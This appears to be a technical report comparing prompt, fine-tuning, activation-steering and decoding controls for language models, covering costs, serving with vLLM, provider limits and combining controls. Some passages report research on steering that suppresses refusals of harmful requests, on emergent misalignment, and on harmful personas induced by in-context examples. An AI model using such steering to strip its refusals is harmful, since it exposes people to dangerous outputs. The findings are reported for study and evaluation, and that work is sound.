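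The formulas fit the measured curves closely, with the share of variation explained (R²) above 0.95 in most cases and never below 0.83. But this is weak evidence for the explanation of why preference flattens, because the preference formula is so flexible. It has nine adjustable numbers for a single smooth curve, since m₀, L and p can differ between positive and negative strengths. For large m, the product m · D(m) behaves like m¹⁻²ᵖ, which keeps growing if p is below one half, levels off if p equals one half, and falls if p is larger, so the formula could also have fitted the opposite result.

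The region is an assumption. A direct test would measure how far steered activations lie from ordinary ones and check whether that distance predicts the damage better than steering strength alone does. The explanation is plausible and consistent with Mishra and colleagues' proof that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt can produce. But that proof concerns only exact matches and gives no reason to expect damage. All three forms show the same trade-off whether or not the explanation is correct.

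#### Form of intervention or training objective

Xu and colleagues also used their analysis to design a training objective, SPLIT. It trains the model to keep both answers probable, which protects utility, and adds a penalty whenever the preference for the wanted answer is below a chosen margin. Because they applied the same objectives to all three forms of intervention, their results help separate the effect of where a control acts from the effect of how it was trained, which most comparisons mix up. The table gives the harmonic mean of AxBench's three ratings, from 0 to 2, for the ten concepts.

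| Training | Gemma: weights | Gemma: LoRA | Gemma: vector | Qwen: weights | Qwen: LoRA | Qwen: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, no training | – | – | 1.06 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Supervised fine-tuning loss | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| RePS | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

On Gemma, the scores of the three forms differ by at most 0.10 when the objective is the same. Changing the objective moves the vector's score by up to 0.20, and training a vector instead of averaging differences adds at least 0.39. On Qwen, the form matters more, and the vector scores best under every objective, even though it has by far the fewest parameters to train. The test is small, with ten concepts, and its designers had an interest in SPLIT doing well. Still, it suggests that when a simple vector loses to LoRA in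 a benchmark, the reason may be that only LoRA was trained, rather than that the vector is a state control and LoRA a structural one.

### Side effects on safety

Research cited by Yang and colleagues has found that steering can also change how biased a model is, how often it refuses requests, and how easily users can talk it into breaking its rules. One suspected cause is entanglement, meaning the model doesn't represent concepts independently, so steering one also changes others. A vector for agreeableness, for example, might make a customer-support model friendlier but also more willing to comply with harmful requests.

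Two benchmarks from 2026 focus on these problems. SteeringSafety, by Siu and colleagues, measures entanglement, meaning what else changes when someone steers a model on one of nine fixed safety perspectives. FaithSteer-BENCH, by Ding and colleagues, tests how reliable a control is in use by checking whether it works under normal conditions, preserves the model's abilities, and still works when conditions change. A control could therefore pass one benchmark and fail the other. Yang and colleagues point out that FaithSteer-BENCH tests each method at only one strength and doesn't measure side effects on safety or language quality, while SteeringSafety is limited to its selected safety concepts.

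SteerScope's safety measures cover only known types of harmful request, multiple-choice questions about bias, and a choice between true and false statements. None would detect a model that gives malicious advice in reply to innocent open questions, as models with emergent misalignment did after narrow fine-tuning. The composite may therefore understate the risks of structural controls in particular.

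### Old models and missing controls

All the steered models in these comparisons have between 2 and 9 billion parameters and date from 2024. Current models are much better at following instructions, which should help prompts most. The Gemma results suggest this too, since the generated prompt produced a larger gain in the intended effect and a smaller loss of relevance on the 9B version than on the 2B version. Changes in activation steering are harder to predict, because some methods did better on the larger model and others did worse. The shop shouldn't apply any of these figures to a current model, and even the order of the methods may be different there.

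None of these studies tests output controls or attention steering. The evidence for both comes mostly from papers that introduce a method. An and colleagues reported 77% accuracy for politeness with their table of word statistics, but this can't be compared with a gain of 1.31 points in SteerScope because the models, targets and scoring all differ.

This gap affects the conclusions. Vectors failed on the exact words in SteerEval, but a decoder is well suited to them because it can raise the logit of a chosen token or reject answers without it. For general targets such as politeness, best-of-n would be an obvious method to compare with the generated prompt, because it doesn't change the activations and so might do less damage.

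In a fair test of best-of-n, the reward model would have to be a different model from the judge that later scores the answers. If they were the same, best-of-n would have an unfair advantage, because it would pick answers that the judge overrates. Ideally, people would also rate a sample of the chosen answers.

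## Cost, access and persistence

Even if best-of-n won such a test, the shop would have to pay for n replies to every question and could send only one. Other controls cost money up front for data and training. Controls that cost more up front often add less to the cost of each reply. Fine-tuning is expensive once and then adds almost nothing per reply, while a long prompt costs little to write but adds to the cost of every reply.

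### Costs before the first reply

Adding a sentence to the system prompt takes only the time needed to write and test it, while automatic prompt search also requires many runs of the model.

The cost of a control that involves training depends partly on how many numbers the training changes. In the earlier example of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning can change all 16,777,216 numbers, while a steering vector has 4,096. LoRA with rank 16 trains 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072, or 1/128 as many as full fine-tuning. At two bytes per number, the full matrix takes about 34 MB, the LoRA module 262 kB and the vector 8 kB. The difference is much larger for a whole model, because full fine-tuning changes hundreds of matrices and LoRA often changes many, while a vector at one layer still has only 4,096 numbers.

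Training also needs memory for each number it changes, usually to store a gradient and two running averages. For this matrix, that means about 50 million extra numbers with full fine-tuning and 393,216 with LoRA.

LoRA saves less computation than memory because training still runs the whole model and passes gradients back through its frozen layers. As a rule of thumb, reading a token takes two arithmetic operations per weight, while training on it takes six with full fine-tuning and about four with LoRA. If the shop fully fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model for three passes over 5,000 conversations of 300 tokens each, it processes 4.5 million tokens and uses about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Calculating a mean-difference vector from 300 pairs of conversations of the same length only requires reading 180,000 tokens, which takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 1/75 as many. Trained vectors lose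 most of this advantage per example because they need gradients too.

The data may well cost the shop more than the computation, because someone has to write or check 5,000 courteous replies, or judge thousands of pairs for preference training. Output controls vary most in how much data they need. A length limit needs none and a table of word statistics needs only counting, but a reward model needs its own training set unless the shop can download a suitable one.

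### Costs for every reply

If a provider charges c_in per prompt token and c_out per reply token, a reply of n tokens to a prompt of m tokens costs

c_in · m + c_out · n

An input control increases m. Best-of-n multiplies the second term by the number of samples. The table lists the estimated extra work for a 100-token reply, mostly using settings from earlier examples.

| Control | Extra work |
|---|---|
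| "Answer politely" | A few prompt tokens |
| 100 demonstrations | About 8,000 prompt tokens |
| Full fine-tuning, or LoRA merged into the weights | None |
| LoRA as a separate module, rank 16 | 0.8% more multiplications in each adapted matrix |
| Steering vector at one layer | 4,096 additions per token |
| Contrasting two system prompts | A second run of the model for every token |
| RAD with 20 candidates | 2,000 scores from a reward model |
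| DeAL with 5 candidates and 32 tokens of lookahead | Up to 16,000 trial tokens |
| Best of 23 | 2,200 more reply tokens and 23 scores |

Waiting time can differ from total computation. A server can generate 23 replies in parallel, so the user waits little longer than for one. DeAL has to finish its trial continuations before it can choose each token, so its reply could take more than 30 times as long.

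Long prompts cost less if they always begin the same way, because the provider can store the keys and values for that opening and charge less to reuse them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the price of reusing such tokens on Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell on 7 October 2026 to $0.10 per million, which is 5% of the normal input price. If the shop put 8,000 tokens of examples before each of 100,000 questions, the examples would cost $1,600 at the normal price and $80 at the lower one, plus a charge for storing them. This only works with fixed examples, because an adapter that draws them at random, or picks the ones most similar to each question, produces a different prompt nearly every time.

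Adding a steering vector can make a model several times slower, even though it requires very little extra arithmetic. An 8-billion-parameter model performs about 16 billion operations per token, and adding the vector takes only another 4,096.

### Why hooks slow down a fast server

Companies usually run models on an inference engine, software for answering many requests quickly. vLLM is a widely used open-source engine, and several of the techniques that make it fast interfere with hooks.

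The most important of these is the CUDA graph. A GPU performs many short operations for each token, and the main processor takes time to start each one. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a CUDA graph records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single command. The operations and memory addresses must stay the same, so the engine records graphs for a set of batch sizes and pads smaller batches to fit. For example, a batch of 31 tokens can use the graph for 32 with one dummy token. An ordinary hook is Python code that runs on the main processor in the middle of the forward pass, so the graph can't include it. The engine then has to start every operation separately again, which is called eager mode.

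*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that graphs saved 3.05 milliseconds per token, making decoding 1.26 times as fast, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model serving one request at a time on an H100 GPU. Engines commonly process the prompt in eager mode and use graphs only to generate the reply, so methods that steer only the prompt, such as ActAdd, should interfere less with graphs.

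Hooks face obstacles besides the conflict between PASTA and FlashAttention. vLLM combines tokens from many requests into one batch, so a hook must find the rows that belong to the request it is meant to steer. The residual stream is also hard to access because vLLM keeps it in two parts. The hook in *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering a small Qwen model, has to edit the sum of the two parts.

Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) measured the total slowdown from steering Llama 3.1 8B in *OrigaMI*. Steering a single layer increased the average time between tokens by 154% with the research library NNsight, by 443% with TransformerLens, and by 1.2% with OrigaMI, their extension of vLLM. They attribute the two larger slowdowns to eager mode. The Qwen measurement suggests that losing the graphs explains only part of them, although the two tests used different GPUs and workloads.

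#### EasySteer and vLLM Hook

EasySteer, developed by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), also builds steering into vLLM. It wraps each layer when vLLM loads the model, then changes the layer's output as the user specifies. To measure speed, they steered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with vectors of zeros, which take time to add but don't change the replies. The table gives tokens per second for replies of up to 2,048 tokens. Pyreft and repeng are older steering libraries that don't use vLLM.

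| Set-up | One request at a time | Many requests |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM without steering | 67.8 | 7,563 |
| EasySteer, one layer | 58.6 | 7,244 |
| EasySteer, all 28 layers | 56.8 | 7,074 |
| EasySteer, three vectors at all layers | 52.3 | 6,854 |
| pyreft, all layers | 27.9 | 653 |
| repeng, all layers | 34.7 | 317 |

With many requests at once, steering all layers with EasySteer slowed vLLM by 6.5%, and EasySteer was 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng. With one request at a time, steering slowed vLLM by 16%, and EasySteer was only 2.0 times as fast as pyreft and 1.6 times as fast as repeng. Most of EasySteer's advantage therefore comes from vLLM's ability to handle many requests at once.

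Blum and colleagues found EasySteer about as fast as OrigaMI for a simple vector. For more complex steering, EasySteer has to leave the CUDA graph at the steered layers, which lowered throughput by up to 39%. Its fast mode doesn't support conditional steering such as CAST, which the shop would need if it wanted apologies only for late parcels. These findings come from the developers of a rival system.

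IBM's vLLM Hook is a plug-in for the same engine, vLLM. The user lists the layers, method, strength and vector in a configuration file. Version 1, which Ko, Fang and colleagues described in *vLLM Hook v1* (4 November 2026), puts the steering operation inside the CUDA graphs by default. They report "only a small decoding overhead" but give no figure. They also advise developers to hook as few internal values as possible, because each one can take extra time and memory. The speed comparison in the project's repository, IBM's *vLLM Hook*, covers reading activations but not changing them.

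### Sharing one model among many users

Suppose a software company runs one 8-billion-parameter model for 100 shops, and each shop wants its own tone. Input controls make this easy because each request includes its own system prompt.

If a company used full fine-tuning to give each of 100 shops its own tone, it would need 100 models. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB, so 100 of them take up 1.6 TB. With LoRA, the company can keep one base model in memory and add 100 modules, which need about 12.5 GB together if each is roughly 1/128 the size of the model. Punica and S-LoRA are systems that select the right module for each request. The company has to keep the modules separate, because merging one into the base model's weights would give every shop the same tone.

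A hundred steering vectors for one layer take up less than 1 MB, so memory is not a problem. Software for state controls is harder to write than software for LoRA because, as Blum and colleagues point out, LoRA modules differ only in their numerical values, while state controls can also differ in where and under what conditions they act. OrigaMI stores one bit for each pair of request and control, and the GPU reads these bits to determine which rows of the batch to change. In vLLM Hook, a request can override the settings in the configuration file.

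OrigaMI can't yet apply different controls to requests that share a cached prompt prefix. A steering vector that acts on the prompt changes the cached keys and values, so an unsteered request shouldn't reuse them.

Output controls that only change logits are easy to keep separate, because each request has its own logits. All 100 shops can share one reward model for politeness. Best-of-n needs no special arrangement either, but a request with 23 samples takes up 23 places in the batch, so the server can handle fewer customers at once.

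### What commercial providers allow

Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can use only the controls that the provider offers, and some of these are disappearing.

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept system prompts. Anthropic recommends them as a replacement for a control that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, no longer accepts. OpenAI's service for storing reusable prompts is due to end on 30 November 2026, according to the company's mid-November list of planned shutdowns. Customers have to move the text into their own software.

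**Fine-tuning.** OpenAI closed fine-tuning to organisations new to it on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model for 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI shuts down their base models, which it will do for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a forum discussion of the May announcement, one customer wrote that only GPT-4.1 models were open to supervised fine-tuning. If that is still true, a model the shop fine-tuned in early January would work for less than two weeks. Anthropic's release notes from late September to 9 November 2026 don't mention fine-tuning, but they list only changes, so Anthropic may still offer it.

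**Temperature.** In its guide to Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells customers to leave out temperature, as well as top_p and top_k, which limit the choice to the most probable tokens. According to earlier Anthropic notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a customer changes any of the three from its default. Since 7 October 2026, the same can happen with Claude Haiku 5.5. According to AWS's undated page *Claude Fable 5.1*, customers who use that model through Amazon can only set the temperature to 1.0.

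OpenAI's rules depend on the model and its settings. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, an undated forum thread, users report that reasoning models generally don't accept parameters such as temperature and top_p. GPT-5.2 accepts both if the customer sets its reasoning effort to "none". OpenAI's undated guide to its newer models lists this effort level for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, so a customer who needs to change the temperature may have to choose a model that allows it.

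**Log-probabilities and token biases.** A token bias is a fixed number that the provider adds to a token's logit. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, another undated thread, a user tried every setting on a GPT-5 chat model and found that it accepted token biases but not requests for log-probabilities. With biases alone, the shop could make "Sorry" more likely throughout a reply, but it couldn't run RAD, which requires the most probable candidates at each step. One user ran these tests on an older model, so the results may not apply to current ones.

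**Prefilled answers.** With prefilling, the customer writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there, so the shop could make every reply start with "Sorry". An undated copy of the *Model Migration Guide* for Claude states that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 already reject prefilling, as does Fable 5.2.

For a customer of Anthropic's newest models, the main steering controls left are therefore the system prompt and a setting for how much effort the model puts into reasoning. If the shop runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it can use all four classes, and no provider can take them away. But it must pay for the hardware and solve the problems with hooks itself.

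### What persistence means in practice

A structural control lasts as long as the checkpoint, which a customer who rents a model doesn't own. For example, a shop with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose its supposedly persistent control on 14 January 2027. The shop can use the prompt "Answer politely" with the next model immediately, but a steering vector doesn't carry over because another model has different activations. Ko and colleagues likewise describe vLLM Hook's configuration files as specific to one model.

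Undoing a temporary control is usually quick. OrigaMI can switch off a steering control in microseconds, whereas restarting vLLM with Llama 3.1 8B takes 28 seconds and interrupts every request in progress. Undoing a prompt takes one edit, but Fable 5.2 returns an error if the shop changes the system prompt and then sends back reasoning that the model produced later in the same conversation. The shop can easily undo fine-tuning only if it kept the old checkpoint.

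If a customer complains about a strange reply from last month, the shop needs to know which controls were active. A prompt is the easiest to check because it is readable text that the shop can store with its code and compare between versions. Since 15 October 2026, a test version of Anthropic's service has also let organisations with a Claude Enterprise plan retrieve each member's saved instructions. For a fine-tuned model, a checksum can prove which checkpoint was used, but the shop can't tell from the weights what the training was for, so it should keep the training data as well. With a state control, it has to record the vector, layer and strength for every request, since these settings can change between requests. An output control may also depend on a reward model, which needs its own version number.

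A temporary control is easy to undo, which makes it suitable for experiments, but it is just as easy to omit. If a developer builds a new chat window and forgets the system prompt, customers get the curt model again. Anthropic's text watermark, a hidden mark in text that Claude generates, can also be missing. According to an entry of 3 November 2026, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the mark if a request changes the temperature. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without its prompts, hooks or decoding rules.

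Developers can't leave out a structural control by accident. This is useful if the model must refuse certain requests no matter who calls it, but it's a drawback if training has also taught the model something harmful. The control isn't permanent, since anyone with the weights can train them further. An occasional curt reply does the shop little harm, so being able to undo its tone control quickly matters more than making sure nobody can leave it out. A company that releases a model to the public has more reason than the shop to put its most important restrictions into the weights.

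| Class | Cost | Access | Persistence | Fineness of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Little to set up, except for automatic search; extra prompt tokens for every reply | A text box | Only while requests include the text | Coarse: wording and number of examples |
| Structural | Usually data and training; little or nothing per reply | Weights and usually gradients, or a provider's fine-tuning service | As long as the checkpoint is in use | Continuous if the user can scale the weight change, otherwise set by training |
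| State | From a few hundred forward passes to full training runs; about 1% more time per token in the best case, several times as much with research libraries | Internal values of the running model | Only while the hook is active, apart from stored keys and values | Continuous, and can vary by layer, token and request |
| Output | Nothing for temperature, a reward model for guided decoding; from almost no extra work per reply to many times the usual amount | Text for best-of-n, logits for most other methods | Only while the decoding rule is in use | Continuous for temperature, biases and rewards; whole numbers for best-of-n |

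## Combining controls from different classes

The classes have different strengths, so the shop may want to use several at once. It could fine-tune the support model on courteous answers, add a politeness vector, put "Answer politely" in the system prompt, and send the best of several replies. In the notation of the four classes, this gives

d(p_θ'^h)(σ(x))

The decoding function d works on a model that has altered weights θ' and hooks h and receives the altered prompt σ(x).

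### The steering pipeline step by step

In IBM's toolkit, a user lists the controls and the software combines them into a steering pipeline. It first prepares them, once, in a fixed order:

1. The structural control trains or merges the weights. If this produces a new model, the later steps use that one.
2. The state control learns what it needs from this model, such as a steering vector.
3. The input control prepares its prompt adapter.
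4. The output control makes its own preparations. SASA, for example, learns its boundary between toxic and non-toxic text.

For each question, the prompt adapter first changes the text, then the state control attaches its hooks, and the output control generates the reply. The software removes the hooks afterwards. Because the state control acts on the adapted prompt, PASTA can emphasise an instruction the adapter has just added. The hooks stay active throughout decoding, so they also affect the trial continuations DeAL uses to look ahead.

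IBM's *Steering Pipelines*, part of the toolkit's documentation, explains that the order in which the toolkit prepares controls makes activation steering fit the updated weights. But this order doesn't ensure that every control fits the others. The code in IBM's *Core* attaches hooks only during generation, so SASA would learn its boundary from unsteered activations and then apply it to steered ones. The state control also learns its vector before the prompt adapter is ready. Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors usually still worked after instructions were added to the prompt, but less well on average.

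The pipeline accepts at most one control per class. In September 2025, IBM said that support for several per class was under active development, but the code of March 2026 still returned an error if a user supplied two from the same class. IBM may have lifted the limit since. A programmer can work around it by combining two methods in one control, for example by writing an adapter that adds both an instruction and examples.

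### Whether a vector survives fine-tuning

Suppose the shop calculates the politeness vector (1, 2) and then fine-tunes the model on product advice. If the average difference between polite and curt answers is now (2, 1), its cosine with the old vector is 0.8, so the old vector still points mostly in the right direction. If the difference is now (2, −1), the cosine is zero, and the old vector has no effect along the direction that separates polite from curt answers.

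In some tests, vectors computed before fine-tuning still worked well afterward. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examined backtracking, in which a model returns to an earlier step of its reasoning. A vector computed from the base model induced backtracking in the reasoning-tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack, so fine-tuning seems to have given an existing direction a new use. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that an honesty direction taken from an aligned model still worked after further fine-tuning. In models with emergent misalignment, it raised the honesty rate from 46.2% to 79.4%.

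*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found larger losses when transferring vectors trained to improve maths. In five cases, vectors from a fine-tuned relative gave a base model between 28% and 74% of the gain from the base model's own vectors. The shop's case is the reverse, a transfer from the base model to the tuned one.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built steering into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all the weights. One edit suppressed the direction for refusing harmful requests, and the other strengthened the direction for brevity. The table gives averages over the five models. For the last column, every prompt also asked for a very brief summary, so the steered figures in that column reflect the combined effect of the instruction and the steering.

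| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Reply length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 90% | 107.8 |
| After steering | 6% | 60.7 |
| Steering, then supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 68.6 |
| Steering, then RLHF | 7% | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought back most of the refusals, although only about 0.1% of its training examples contained one. The brevity effect survived fully in three models, but Qwen3 14B kept only 29% of it and SOLAR 10.7B kept none. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the table doesn't show that RLHF generally preserves such effects better than supervised fine-tuning.

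On average, fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edits' changes to the weights, so the models must have recovered the old behaviour in some other way. The shop therefore can't compare weights to check whether steering still works, and has to test the replies again after each round of training. Recalculating a mean-difference vector takes only a few hundred forward passes, so there is little reason to keep using an old one.

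### Measuring an interaction

Two controls interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is on. For controls A and B, the interaction is

I = S_AB − S_A − S_B + S₀

Here S₀ is the score without either control, S_A and S_B are the scores with each control alone, and S_AB is the score with both. In an invented example, politeness scores out of 100 are 40 without steering, 60 with the prompt, 55 with the vector and 68 with both. The separate gains are 20 and 15, so without an interaction the combination would score 75. The interaction is 68 − 60 − 55 + 40 = −7, perhaps because the vector partly repeats what the prompt already does. The combination still scores higher than either control alone, so a negative interaction isn't a reason to avoid it.

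### PASTA with DeAL

IBM's *Composite Steering for Truthfulness* combines a state control, PASTA, with an output control, DeAL, on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. PASTA increased attention at six attention heads to an instruction to answer truthfully and avoid common misconceptions. DeAL searched among possible continuations, looking ahead 15, 20 or 25 tokens. In each set-up, the model answered 147 TruthfulQA questions about misconceptions, language and the paranormal five times, and a larger Qwen model judged the answers. The table gives the percentages of truthful and informative answers, with a lookahead of 20 tokens for DeAL.

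| PASTA strength | Truthful, no DeAL | Truthful, DeAL | Informative, no DeAL | Informative, DeAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 27.9 | 42.3 | 86.9 | 64.9 |
| 1 | 24.8 | 42.7 | 87.8 | 65.2 |
| 5 | 29.1 | 47.2 | 89.8 | 65.3 |
| 20 | 27.3 | 49.5 | 89.7 | 65.6 |

At a strength of 20, PASTA alone did not improve truthfulness, but adding it to DeAL raised truthfulness by 7.2 points. The interaction, or the gain beyond the sum of the two methods' separate effects, is 49.5 − 27.3 − 42.3 + 27.9 = 7.8 points. The combination also balances truthfulness and informativeness better than DeAL's most truthful setting, a lookahead of 15, which gave 48.3% truthful answers but only 54.0% informative ones.

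Chance may account for part of this interaction. PASTA's strength appears to be a multiplier, in which case a strength of 1 should leave attention unchanged, yet the first two rows differ by 3.1 points without DeAL. With the second row as the baseline instead of the first, the interaction shrinks to 4.2 points. The interaction also varies with the lookahead, and is slightly negative at a PASTA strength of 5 and a lookahead of 15.

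Miehling and colleagues hypothesize that the combination helps because PASTA gives DeAL a better and more varied set of candidates, from which DeAL picks the most truthful. This is plausible, since DeAL can do little if every candidate repeats the same misconception. Testing this would require scoring the candidates with and without PASTA before DeAL chooses among them.

The sample answers are weak evidence for the hypothesis. With DeAL alone, the answer about when the Declaration of Independence was signed broke off at "August 2, 18", while the answer with PASTA and DeAL combined ended with "1776". But the lookahead was 15 tokens for the first answer and 20 for the second, so the difference may not be due to PASTA.

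DeAL's reward also compares each candidate with the benchmark's own lists of correct and incorrect answers. A shop using DeAL would have no such lists for new questions. The test can show how two controls interact, but its truthfulness scores are weak evidence of what DeAL would achieve in use.

### Prompts with steering vectors

Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire, takes a description such as "be creative" and adjusts interpretable features in the model to match. A small test in early 2025 combined it with prompts for ten goals, with 30 questions each, on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5. The combination had the strongest effect on behaviour, scoring about 0.4 points higher than, apparently, the prompt alone. But Auto Steer alone lowered coherence by about 0.6 points, and the combination also lowered it. With Auto Steer set to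 creativity, one story about a magical forest ended up repeating "ideas" over and over. The figures are rough, but they suggest that a prompt doesn't restore the coherence lost through a badly chosen activation change.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for how examples in the prompt combine with a steering vector. They asked models whether they would say certain statements, with up to 128 example answers from a persona in the prompt, and steered them with CAA at different strengths. If p is the probability of the answer that matches the persona, then

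log [p / (1 − p)] = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. The constants a, b, γ and α are fitted to the data, and b sets the starting point. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the examples as evidence for the persona and the vector as a change in the persona's prior probability. The two effects add up on the log-odds scale.

They don't add up as probabilities. Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The formula then gives these probabilities:

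| | No vector | Vector, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.0025 | 0.018 |
| 16 examples | 0.119 | 0.500 |

The log-odds are −6 with neither control, −4 and −2 with each control alone, and 0 with both, so the interaction is 0 − (−2) − (−4) + (−6) = 0. In probabilities, it is 0.500 − 0.119 − 0.018 + 0.0025 ≈ 0.37. Whether two controls interact can therefore depend on the scale, and a shop should state which one it uses. A shop that tested each control separately might discard both as too weak, although together they raise the probability to 0.5.

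The formula also predicts how many examples it takes to reach a probability of one half:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the example, this is 36 without the vector and 16 with it. Beyond that point, a few more examples or a slightly stronger vector can change the model's behaviour abruptly. The same could happen with a harmful persona.

Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities, which is impressive for so few adjustable numbers. A sentiment task with three possible labels gave similar results. But the formula describes averages over many prompts and only distinguishes a target concept from everything else. It breaks down when steering is too strong, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

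In their tests, vectors calculated with examples already in the prompt had a weaker effect than vectors of the same length calculated from a single question. The shop could still try including "Answer politely" when it calculates its vector, to make the two controls fit each other, but this may not help.

### Training weights and activations together

Small changes to weights and to activations can have the same effect, so training both may be redundant. Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA module and a steering module together and found that both learned nearly the same directions early in training. To prevent this overlap, they remove the part of the steering module's output that lies along the directions of LoRA's changes. If LoRA's changes lie along (1, 0), a steering change of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

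The comparison covered nine cases, pairing each of three models with each of three sets of questions. Joint training beat the better of its two components in three cases without the remedy and in six with it. A single LoRA module of rank 16, which has slightly more parameters than the combination, is a harder baseline to beat. The combination beat it in five cases and tied in one, but lost by 5.0 points in another and averaged 0.4 points less overall. Joint training can therefore help, but enlarging the LoRA module worked about as well.

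*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) provides further evidence of overlap. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, the study compared training one constant vector per layer with training a LoRA module. The average accuracies were almost identical, at 0.746 and 0.745. The vectors pointed in similar directions to LoRA's average change, with a cosine of 0.64, compared with 0.06 for a LoRA module with random weights.

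By contrast, examples in the prompt caused an average shift nearly at right angles to LoRA's. This gives some reason to expect that a prompt adds more to a fine-tuned model than a vector does. But different directions can lead to the same behaviour, so the shop would have to compare the replies.

*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also combines the two classes, by adding a steering vector to the activations during training. This changes the gradients and therefore the weights the model learns. The paper reports set-ups that reliably helped in both supervised training and reinforcement learning.

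### Several vectors at once

The shop might also want replies that are both polite and brief. Adding two constant vectors at the same layer is the same as adding their sum, so one hook is enough. The vectors can still interfere. For example, with the politeness vector v = (1, 2) and a brevity vector u = (2, −2), adding v alone raises the activation's dot product with v by 1² + 2² = 5. Adding u changes it by 2 − 4 = −2, which cancels 40% of the push towards politeness.

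The shop can remove the part of u that lies along v:

u' = u − (u·v / v·v) v = (2, −2) + 0.4 · (1, 2) = (2.4, −1.2)

The dot product of u' and v is zero, so adding the brevity vector no longer reduces the push towards politeness. The push towards brevity weakens slightly, since the dot product with u falls from 8 to 7.2. If polite replies need more words, no choice of vectors can remove the conflict completely. Even vectors at right angles can interact in later layers, which aren't linear, and each added vector moves the activation further from its usual values.

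### Sixteen runs for four controls

When several controls are active, it is hard to tell how much each contributes, because the measured gain from each depends on the order in which they are added. In the invented example, the prompt accounts for 20 points if the shop adds it first, but only 13 if the shop adds it after the vector.

A full factorial design avoids this by testing every combination. Four controls that are either on or off have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. To find the average effect of the politeness vector, the shop averages the difference across the eight pairs of runs that differ only in the vector. To find the interaction between the prompt and the vector, it calculates I for each of the four combinations of the other two controls and averages the results. It should do the same for side effects, since two controls that are harmless separately may together make replies too long.

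The shop needs two politeness vectors for this, one calculated from the base model and one from the fine-tuned model. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of combining the controls with the effect of using an outdated vector.

With 200 test questions, the 16 runs produce 3,200 final replies. If the output control is best-of-23 sampling, the eight runs that use it need 23 candidates per question, so the model generates 38,400 replies in total. Testing each control at three strengths as well as "off" would take 4⁴ = 256 runs.

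A smaller design uses six runs: one without controls, one with all four, and four that each leave out one control. With it, the shop can find a control it could drop without losing anything. But if the prompt and the vector have the same effect, leaving out either one will hardly matter, and the shop might wrongly conclude that it needs neither.
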